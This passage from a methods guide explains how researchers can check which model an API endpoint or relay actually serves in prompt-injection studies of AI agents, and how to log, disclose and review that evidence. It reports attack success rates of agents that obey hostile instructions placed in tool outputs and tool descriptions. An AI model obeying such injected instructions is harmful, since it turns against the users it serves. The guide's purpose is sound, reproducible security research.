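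Some endpoints return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. Chauvin and colleagues (2026), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to monitor an endpoint over time. They repeatedly request a single output token and test whether the average log-probability of each candidate token has changed. This method can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, and they report that it costs a thousandth as much as existing methods. It would suit a study that runs for several weeks on one host, though a move to new hardware might trigger an alarm even if the weights were unchanged.

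API-TAIL can't use an endpoint's log-probabilities in place of the weights, because many services return them for only the top 20 tokens. The most informative tokens in a substitute's replies are often ones the named model ranked far lower. When Mei and colleagues limited their scoring to the top 20, detection on long Qwen replies fell from 69% to 8%.

### Why small and partial substitutions escape

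*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested detection methods against providers that try to evade them. Tests that compare returned text failed when the provider served a compressed version of the same model or sent only part of the traffic to a substitute. Log-probabilities were no more dependable, because they vary between honest servers. Even with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, hosted output did not match local runs.

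Model Equality Testing, described in the previous section, illustrates the problem with partial substitution. If the endpoint sends a fraction $\rho$ of its requests to a substitute, the test's expected statistic is

$$\mathrm{MMD}_{\rho}=\rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}_{1},$$

where $\mathrm{MMD}_1$ is the value when the substitute answers everything. In the earlier example, full substitution gave a statistic of 6, so substitution in 10% of requests would give 0.06. The tester would need roughly 100 times as many replies to tell this apart from chance. API-TAIL has an advantage here because the number of unusual replies falls in proportion to $\rho$, not to its square.

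The later version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". API-TAIL's results suggest this is too strong for partial substitution when the tester has the weights, since 200 requests were enough to detect most of the 10% mixtures. The claim still holds for closely related models and compressed weights, which are often the cheapest substitutes for a host to use. No check of this kind can work for a proprietary model whose weights the tester can't obtain.

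### Proof from the server

A host can instead supply evidence of what it ran. Such evidence can't expose a reseller who refuses to provide it, but a tester can choose a host that does. The methods below cover different parts of the path from harness to weights.

| Method | What it ties together | Who must cooperate | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested model server | The reply, the serving software and the weights | The host | That the software has no faults |
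| Attested router | The tester's exact request and one provider's exact reply | The router's operator | Which model the provider ran |
| Signed response | The reply and the provider's identity | The provider | That the provider ran the model it names |
| Proof for sampled requests | The reply and the claimed weights, within a tolerance | The host | What happened on requests outside the sample |

#### Attested model servers

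A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. Cai and colleagues propose running the model inside one. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe how a remote user checks an enclave:

1. The hardware calculates a measurement, which is a hash of the software loaded into the enclave.
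2. The user sends a fresh random number, so that the host can't reuse an old answer.
3. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the measurement, the random number and the encryption key of the current connection.
4. The user's software checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value, and only then sends the prompt.

To cover the weights as well, the measured software can contain their checksum and load only a file that matches it. With an open model, the tester can calculate the same checksum from the published weights. A proprietary developer could publish the checksum of each snapshot without releasing the weights, which would let a tester confirm that two runs months apart used the same file.

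An attestation can also cover the chat template, numerical precision and default system prompt if they are part of the measured software. That would address most of the host differences that make statistical checks hard to calibrate. But the measurement only identifies the software, so a parser that discards valid tool calls would still pass. Someone still has to read the source code, build it and confirm that the result has the same measurement.

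Cai and colleagues found that enclaves add only a modest performance overhead, but the hardware protection is not absolute. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* lists the usual objections, that attacks can extract secrets through side effects such as timing and that users must trust the chip maker. For a tester who wants to know which model answered, altered software or a stolen signing key matters more than a leaked prompt. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk describes CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's enclaves for virtual machines. It also notes that in 2022 some vulnerable machines still passed attestation as trusted months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

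#### Attested routers

An attested router protects the path between the tester and the provider. In AEGIS, a router built by Xie and colleagues, an enclave receives the tester's encrypted request and forwards it unchanged. The router's operator still handles accounts and billing but sees only details such as the length, timing and token count of each exchange. The enclave can contact only the provider addresses written into its measured software.

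This design would rule out several faults that auditors found at relays. An operator couldn't change the model name in a request, insert a system prompt, drop old messages or add tool calls to a reply. In one test, Xie and colleagues gave the operator's side a different model name from the one in the request, and the provider still received the original. The provider doesn't need to change anything, because it receives an ordinary request.

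The protection adds little delay. For a small request, the router took a median of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with about a second for the model call. The delay grew to 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request, which is far larger than most agent conversations. How much work it takes to check the code is harder to judge. The part that handles plaintext is 851 lines long, and in a small trial one coding agent found eight of ten planted faults and another found all ten.

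AEGIS's guarantee extends only as far as the provider's address. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider is honest, so AEGIS doesn't protect against a model alias that changes what it points to, a fallback or a provider that serves the wrong weights. One of the three services they connected to was OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other hosts, so the tester would know that OpenRouter received the exact request but not which host answered it.

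#### Signed responses and sampled proofs

A provider could also digitally sign each reply, and the tester could check the signature with the provider's public key. A relay could still read the exchange, but any change to the reply would make the signature invalid. The signature should cover the request and the model name as well as the reply. Otherwise, a relay could send the request to a cheaper model from the same provider and return a reply with a valid signature.

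A tester can save signed replies and publish them with the transcripts for reviewers to check later. An attested session is proof only for the person who took part in it, unless the router also issues signed receipts. A signature records only what the provider says it ran. In 2025, Anthropic sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to wrongly configured servers, and signatures on those replies would still have been valid.

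*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes how a server can prove more than the model's identity without special hardware. The server produces a mathematical proof about how far its calculation departed from a full-precision run of the claimed model. The proof allows for small differences, because the same calculation gives slightly different numbers on different processors. To limit the extra computation, the server produces proofs for only a sample of requests.

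Even a small sample can catch a modest substitution rate if the server can't predict which requests the tester will choose. Suppose the tester demands proofs for 1% of requests, the host substitutes the model on 10%, and every substituted reply in the sample fails. About one request in 1,000 would expose the host, so a study with 3,000 requests would have a 95% chance of catching it. A host that substituted only 1% would escape detection in the same study about three times in four.

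#### Who offers proof now

Testers of the leading proprietary models do not appear to have any of these options. In their mid-2026 survey of related systems, Xie and colleagues say that signed responses depend on providers opting in, and they warn router operators not to assume that providers will add such features. They name no attested service for the public model APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and they treat OpenAI's and Google's APIs as ordinary web addresses that can't attest to what they run.

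Apple and Meta use enclaves to protect users' data in their own assistant features, but security researchers can't use those to test a model of their choice. Smaller companies, including Tinfoil and Edgeless Systems, sell access to attested model servers, but customers must choose from the models those companies host. OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala Network offer attested gateways. According to Xie and colleagues, these gateways alter requests inside the enclave, and the client can verify the enclave only after sending its prompt. A tester who uses one should find out which software the attestation covers and whether that includes the model.

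### Hosting the weights

A team that runs an open model itself can confirm that it has the right weights by comparing checksums. It also controls the precision, template, system prompt and sampling settings. If the team rents its machines, it still depends on a cloud company, but a company that charges for machine time has little to gain from swapping the weights.

Self-hosting doesn't guarantee the right configuration, as the failed tool calls from Kimi K2 on vLLM showed. A team should therefore run the tool-call comparison described earlier before it starts attacking its own server. The results of those attacks will apply only to that server, so to learn how safe an agent is on a particular commercial host, the team has to test that host.

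API-TAIL requires hardware that can run the model, so the choice between hosting a model and auditing someone else's endpoint depends largely on the size of the study. Scoring 200 replies from either model took two to eight minutes on one GPU, and the API charges were under 16 cents. Setting the threshold takes more work, because the tester has to generate thousands of replies under different configurations. For a few hundred short episodes on a model of this size, running the whole study locally is probably simpler. An audit makes more sense for many thousands of requests or several hosts, because the team can reuse the threshold.

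The largest open models need machines that many research groups can't afford for long. A group could rent suitable hardware for a day, run a random sample of the attack cases on verified weights, and run the same cases through the commercial host. The sample would need to be about as large as in the comparison with the official API described earlier. If the two rates agree, the group can run the remaining cases on the cheaper host, though it might miss smaller shifts or later changes.

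## Recording, disclosing and reviewing the model used

Checking an endpoint protects a study only if the team can later connect the check to particular results. If a provider announces a fault three months after publication, the team needs to know which episodes ran during the affected hours. The team also needs evidence to show a reader who doubts that the reported model was the one used. Both depend on records the harness saves during the test.

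### What to keep for each request

The harness should save one record for every request, including failed attempts and retries. Different fields expose different faults.

| Field | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| Endpoint address, account and price group | Requests that took an unintended route |
| Requested and returned model names | A moved alias, a redirect or a fallback |
| Upstream host, if the router reports it | A change of host during an episode |
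| Start time and response time | Overlap with a provider's known fault, or unstable routing |
| Every setting sent, including defaults | Different configurations in the compared runs |
| Input, cached, reasoning and output tokens | Hidden instructions, dropped history or shortened reasoning |
| Stop reason, refusal category, fallback marks | Blocked requests that look like resistance |
| Hash of the full request | Attack or defence text that never reached the model |
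| Raw response, before any parsing | Lost tool calls, or calls to tools that the tester didn't offer |
| Attempt number | Retries that replaced an earlier answer |

Every record should include the returned model name because it can vary within a run. When Wu and colleagues audited one relay, they requested the same model throughout, but 101 of 185 GPT-6 Astra responses carried a dated snapshot name and the rest carried the undated one. They could not tell whether the requests had taken different routes. Relays may also sell one model through several price groups with different suppliers. When one relay's access arrangements changed during data collection, the team excluded its partial results for the affected model.

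Response times can reveal instability that the model name doesn't show. Zhang and colleagues measured how much response times varied at 24 shadow API endpoints on two benchmarks, giving 48 comparisons with the official APIs. In 35% of them, the shadow endpoint's standard deviation was more than twice the official API's, and all of these cases involved Gemini or DeepSeek models. Automatic retries or a change of supplier could cause this variation.

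Evaluators need a fixed rule for retries as well as a log of them. Wu and colleagues kept the first readable response to each question and never let a retry replace a completed answer or a refusal. An agent harness that repeats a refused request until the model complies gives the attacker extra chances, which would raise the attack success rate.

Hashes work like the checksums described earlier, so a team can use them to check whether two requests had the same text. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, used hashes and saved requests to re-examine their own earlier test of four small open-weight models. They had planned to include a collection of attack texts and several defences, but the records showed that the harness never sent the attack texts. It did deliver hostile instructions written into the tools' descriptions and advertised capabilities. Requests labelled with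 different defences were identical, which means the defences never ran and a comparison based on the labels would not have measured their effects.

The endpoint supplies the returned name, the host and the token counts, so these fields record what the service reported. The tester's own harness produces the hash, the settings and the times. Keeping the two groups separate shows which entries a dishonest relay could have faked. The records need little storage, since 5,000 requests of 40 kilobytes each take up 200 megabytes. The harness should remove API keys before saving the records.

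### Records for the models that write and grade attacks

Evaluators need to keep the same records for the models that write attacks, grade episodes and simulate tools, plus the prompt or scoring rules those models received. In AgentRedBench, the workplace-software benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and judged the attacks and also helped choose the test cases. Dingeto and Leeney began with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which an attack on Haiku had at least partly succeeded. If another model had answered under Haiku's name during that stage, the benchmark would contain different scenarios, and checking the agent's model would not reveal why.

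A wrong setting on the attacking model can make the target look robust. In Dingeto and Leeney's first run, 75 attacks on Gemini 3 Flash failed before the agent saw any hostile text, because a limit on reply length had cut off the attacking model's output and left it unreadable. They raised the limit and reran those scenarios. Without the attacking model's raw responses and settings, a team could easily count such cases as resisted attacks.

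Graders can also be wrong when no model is involved. Ahmed and Abbas graded episodes with ordinary code that received a flag based on whether the tool text was hostile. If the agent used two tools exactly as the user had authorised, the code could record a harmless success when the text was clean and a successful attack when it was hostile. They propose changing only the experimental label while keeping the agent's behaviour fixed, and rejecting the grader if its verdict changes.

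The same precaution applies to human graders and LLM judges. Wu and colleagues hid the relay's identity, the model's name and the first judge's verdict from the people who reviewed free-form answers. An attack study can remove the model name and the defence label from each transcript before grading.

### Repeating checks during a run

A relay that substitutes a model in only some requests may pass a single check. Suppose it substitutes a fraction $\rho$ of requests at random, and a probe recognises the substitute with probability $d$. The chance that at least one of $k$ probes catches it is

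$$1-(1-\rho d)^k.$$

At $\rho = 0.1$ and $d = 0.9$, 20 probes catch the substitution 85% of the time and 50 probes catch it 99%. Zhang and colleagues suggest one check every few thousand requests. In a study with 10,000 requests, a probe every 2,000 gives only five probes, which would catch this relay 38% of the time.

A probe could be a batch of ten of the obscure factual questions described earlier. Suppose the official model's answers differ from its stored answers 2% of the time, and the substitute's differ from them 50% of the time. A rule that flags a batch with three or more differences would flag the substitute in about 95% of batches and wrongly flag the official model in about one in 1,000. At the price Fang and colleagues paid to test GPT-6 Astra, 60 batches would cost about 75 cents, or more with the agent's tool descriptions attached.

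If each probe wrongly flags an honest endpoint 1% of the time, 50 probes will raise at least one false alarm in 39.5% of honest runs. Requiring three flags lowers this to 1.4% and still catches the 10% substitution 88% of the time. The team should count flags over the whole run rather than dismiss a flag after a few clean repeats, because a relay making that substitution would pass five further probes 62% of the time.

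The formula assumes that the relay selects a model separately for each request. If it instead substitutes another model for one continuous tenth of the run, two of 20 evenly spaced probes would fall in that period and detect the substitution 99% of the time. Twenty probes sent together at the start would miss the substitution unless it happened then.

#### Deciding in advance when to stop

A team that investigates its endpoint only after a surprising result will miss errors that produce the results it expected. It should therefore write its stopping rules before the first run. Wu and colleagues set the rule for continuing or ending their pilot before looking at any of its responses.

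For an attack study, the rules should state how many flags stop the run, which episodes the team will discard, and when it will abandon the route. When a check raises a flag, Wu and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison under the same conditions before changing any setting. If the flags cluster in time, the team can discard every episode between the last clean probe before the cluster and the first clean probe after it, whether or not the attack succeeded. If the flags are scattered, the whole run is suspect.

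With frequent probes, the team discards fewer episodes per flag. If each episode has eight requests, the period around one flag contains about 20 episodes with a probe every 80 requests and 500 with a probe every 2,000. If the team runs each case with and without the defence in close succession, discarding a period removes about the same number of episodes from each condition.

### Testing the four-stage protocol

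Zhang and colleagues say that researchers should treat a shadow API as an untrusted instrument. They propose four stages of checks before use and recommend avoiding any endpoint that fails one:

1. Run LLMmap and flag a wrong match or an excessive distance from the official profile.
2. Run Model Equality Testing and flag a statistically significant difference from the official API.
3. Run at least three separate sessions on a benchmark. Flag the endpoint if the standard deviation of its accuracy exceeds 5%, or if the standard deviation of its response time exceeds 15% of the average.
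4. Check who operates the service and whether the operator has a business registration.

Zhang and colleagues measured false-alarm rates only for the first two stages, at 3% and 4.67%. If the accuracy and response-time rules each raised a false alarm 5% of the time, and the four false alarms were independent, an honest endpoint would fail 16.5% of the time. Fang and colleagues found a higher false-alarm rate for LLMmap (5 of 16 honest endpoints). At that rate, an honest endpoint would fail 41% of the time.

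The official API might fail the response-time rule. Its response times for GPT-5 on AIME, the mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 189 seconds. If the rule applies to individual requests, the endpoint would pass only if its average response took at least 21 minutes. Relay A's GPT-5 endpoint, which matched GLM-4-9B in fingerprinting, had a standard deviation of 69 seconds. If both endpoints had the same average response time, relay A's would come closer to passing than the official one.

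The rule makes more sense for session averages. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so if the delays were independent, the session average would have a standard deviation of about 35 seconds. GPT-5 would then need an average response time of roughly four minutes to meet the limit. A better rule would compare the relay's variation with the official API's during the same hours, much as Zhang and colleagues did in their audit.

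How often the accuracy rule fails an endpoint serving the stated model depends heavily on the size of the benchmark. If session scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that three sessions exceed the 5-point limit is $e^{-(5/\sigma)^2}$. With 30 independent questions and 85% accuracy, $\sigma$ is 6.5 points and such an endpoint fails 56% of the time. With 200 questions, it fails about 2% of the time. The real rates would be lower, because a model tends to get the same questions right each time.

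A relay that always serves the same weaker model can also pass the third stage, since its scores will be steady. The protocol would catch this fault more reliably if it also compared average accuracy with the official API's.

The registration check tests a seller's accountability, since registration does not show whether the seller serves the right model. At least 15 of the 17 shadow APIs would fail it because unidentified individuals run them. In practice, the protocol therefore comes close to the ban that Zhang and colleagues themselves consider unworkable for researchers in restricted regions.

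Avoiding every endpoint with at least one flag would leave few to choose from, even without the registration check. Zhang and colleagues combined their evidence on fingerprints, output distributions, accuracy and response times, and found that only four of the 24 endpoints had no flags.

Their checklist for researchers is more practical. It asks them to publish:

- the full endpoint address, model version, access date and pricing tier;
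- raw responses, with the address, model identifier, response time, token counts and log-probabilities for each request;
- accuracy in at least three runs, the LLMmap distance and the Model Equality Testing p-value.

An agent study should also report its settings, tool definitions, stop reasons and upstream host, and list the requested and returned model names separately. If it reports an LLMmap distance, it should include the official API's distance for comparison, because the normal value varies by model.

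### What recent papers disclose

Four of the agent security papers described in this section and earlier ones give readers very different means of repeating the work.

| Study | What it discloses | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sakib and colleagues | OpenRouter, temperature zero, model identifiers, episode counts | Request the same names and recalculate the margins of error |
| Dingeto and Leeney | Eight production model names, default sampling | Request the same names while they still reach the same versions |
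| Wu and Lim | One required version, checked on every call | Attribute the result to one version label and rerun it while that version is available |
| Ahmed and Abbas | Open weights, revisions, precision, software version | Rerun the models on private hardware |

Sakib and colleagues publish episode counts, which let readers judge how precise each rate is. GPT-4.1 obeyed attacks in tool outputs in 96% of Slack episodes, but there were only 25, so the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 99%. GPT-5.4 obeyed none in 105 episodes of the same suite. It is less clear from the model identifiers exactly what was tested, because several of the 13 models have open weights that many hosts can serve. Anyone repeating the test through OpenRouter also needs the host's name.

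Dingeto and Leeney list model names such as gpt-5.4, claude-haiku-4-5 and gemini-3-flash-preview. The OpenAI names have no date, and all three Google models are previews, which Google can retire at short notice. A study that uses undated names should always give the dates of its runs, so that readers can compare them with the providers' changelogs.

Their paper also gives conflicting accounts of its denominator. It says in one place that scenarios in which the attacking model failed to produce an attack are excluded, and in another that they count as failed attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 14 such cases among 215 scenarios. If its reported rate of 32% includes them, excluding them would raise it to about 34%.

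In Wu and Lim's last two experiments, all 35,700 calls returned the version name jev-1.13.0. They also ran their original attack three times with identical requests, and the share of calls that chose the attacker's action matched in 506 of 510 cases. This is unusually good evidence of stability, but it relies on the developer's version label. Outsiders can repeat the test only while the developer offers that version.

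Disclosure will probably remain this uneven across papers until publishers ask for specific information. Zhang and colleagues want conference organisers to have reviewers flag undisclosed or unverified third-party endpoints, as they might flag a dataset of unknown origin. Evaluation software can help by saving the required fields automatically, as Inspect already does for fallbacks.

### A sample disclosure statement

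A statement of about 250 words can cover the most important facts. The developer, model, router and results in this example are invented.

> We tested larch-3-2026-06-10, a snapshot from Larch AI, from 7 to 18 September 2026. We used the Switchyard router, with Larch AI as the only permitted host and fallbacks off. Every response carried the expected model and host names, but the router supplied both and we could not verify them independently. We set the temperature to 1, reasoning effort to medium and the reply limit to 8,000 tokens, and Larch AI's safeguards were on. We ran each of 300 cases once with the defence and once without, in random order, for a total of 600 episodes and 4,800 requests. An open-weight model, whose checksum we publish, wrote the attacks. We used ordinary code to judge success, without giving it the defence label. After we excluded four undefended and three defended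 episodes that timed out, the attack success rates were 29.4% without the defence (87 of 296) and 18.2% with it (54 of 297). These rates count the five undefended and seven defended episodes that safeguards blocked as failed attacks. Excluding them gives 29.9% and 18.6%. To check for model substitution, we sent one probe every 80 requests, 60 in total, and had decided to stop after three flags. One probe raised a flag. We estimate that this rule has a 94% chance of detecting substitution in 10% of requests and a 64% chance of detecting it in 5%. We publish all transcripts and request hashes.

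If space is short, the access route, dates and rates should stay in the main text, and the rest can go in an appendix. A team that used a shadow API should write "an endpoint sold as larch-3" instead of the model's name, including in tables and the abstract, where readers are most likely to find the result.

### What disclosure costs the authors

Researchers who name a shadow API in a paper can be admitting that they broke a developer's terms, and they could lose their accounts as a result. A student may have more to lose than a senior colleague. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to the researchers whose papers used shadow APIs, and chose not to reproduce particular papers, partly to protect those researchers' anonymity.

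Publishing complete logs can also expose people. Wu and colleagues published anonymised results but kept their full requests, responses and failure logs private because these could identify the relays and reveal account information. Logs from attack studies need extra care because they may contain working attacks against products that people still use.

It would be fairer for conferences to require authors to disclose that they used an undocumented relay than to reject every paper that admits to using one. Authors would report the dates and the results of any checks, and could give the relay's address to the editors in confidence. Reviewers could then limit what the paper claims about the named model. Rejecting these papers would give authors a reason to hide the relay, which reviewers can rarely detect, and would most harm researchers in countries where developers don't sell access.

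Under this compromise, readers who don't know the relay's address can't test it. But shadow APIs close often enough that even a published address may soon be useless. Saved transcripts and a comparison with the official API would help readers more than the address.

### Questions for a reviewer, in order

A reviewer with limited time should start with the faults that could undermine the whole result.

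1. **Where did the requests go?** If the answer is an undocumented relay, the reviewer should ask for a comparison with the official API. Some relays now display a "model verification passed" badge on their pricing pages, but a seller's badge is not independent evidence.
2. **Which version answered, and when?** The paper should give the requested and returned names, with dates.
3. **Did the compared runs share a route, a period and settings?** If not, a claimed benefit from a defence may come from another change.
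4. **What does the denominator include?** The authors should account for refusals, timeouts, invalid tool calls and failures of the attacking model.
5. **Do the counts add up?** Wu and Lim report 54,060 calls in their main experiments and 64,860 in total, and they explain the difference as pilots and reruns. An unexplained gap could hide discarded runs.
6. **Which models wrote and graded the attacks?** The grader should not have known which condition it was judging.
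7. **Could the checks have found an error large enough to matter?** A clean fingerprint from the first day doesn't answer this.

If the authors can't answer the first two questions, the reviewer can still accept a result about the endpoint, as long as the paper doesn't attribute it to the model. A missing answer about the denominator is usually easier to fix, because the authors can recalculate the rate from their logs.

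### When a published result proves doubtful

Doubt about the model used may arise from an audit of a relay, a provider's report of a fault, or a failed attempt to repeat the work. The authors should first save all their logs and account records, along with the relay's current price list, since the service may close. They should then work out which claims depend on the suspect requests. A faulty grader affects every comparison, while a fault that lasted one afternoon may affect only a few episodes.

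If the official API still offers the model, the best remedy is to rerun the experiments. The rerun should cover every compared condition, and the team may also have to tune its attacks again. Zhang and colleagues estimate that each paper's rerun would take $50 to $500 in API charges and 40 hours of work at $50 an hour. If 30% of the 187 exposed papers needed a rerun, the total would be $115,000 to $140,000. Most of the cost is researchers' time, so a discount on API charges alone would not help much.

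If the model is no longer available, the authors can bound the result by calculating a range from the largest plausible share of substituted episodes, as described earlier. They can keep any conclusion that holds across the whole range.

If the range is too wide, the result may still be a valid measurement of the endpoint. Authors can relabel "GPT-5" as "an endpoint sold as GPT-5 by an undocumented relay, October 2025" and withdraw any ranking that depended on the model's identity.

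A correction should give the old and new figures, the cause, and how many episodes were affected. The authors should also notify the maintainers of any leaderboard or survey that reused the old figures.

Ahmed and Abbas were able to correct many of their results because they had kept good records. They rebuilt their grader so that it no longer received the experimental label, and it reclassified 58 results from attacks or attempts to authorised, harmless completions. Three verified transfers of protected data remained, along with one case of unauthorised forwarding. Another 84 of the 180 distinct requests had produced output that the harness could not interpret, and Ahmed and Abbas did not count these as resistance.

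The count of 180 requests is a correction of the original study's 10,200 rows, which included repeated requests. The models always chose their most likely next word, so repeating a request produced the same output each time. Treating all 10,200 rows as independent episodes would have made the margin of error about 7.5 times narrower than one based on 180. Even 180 overstates the variety, because the requests came from only 15 distinct tasks.

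The new grader still involves judgement. Two people reviewed the 96 interpretable requests without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with each other on every request but disagreed with the grader on four. Ahmed and Abbas published the disagreement and left the grader's rules unchanged. They also did not estimate an attack success rate from the remaining cases, because correcting wrong labels from the records could not make up for attacks and defences that the harness had never sent.
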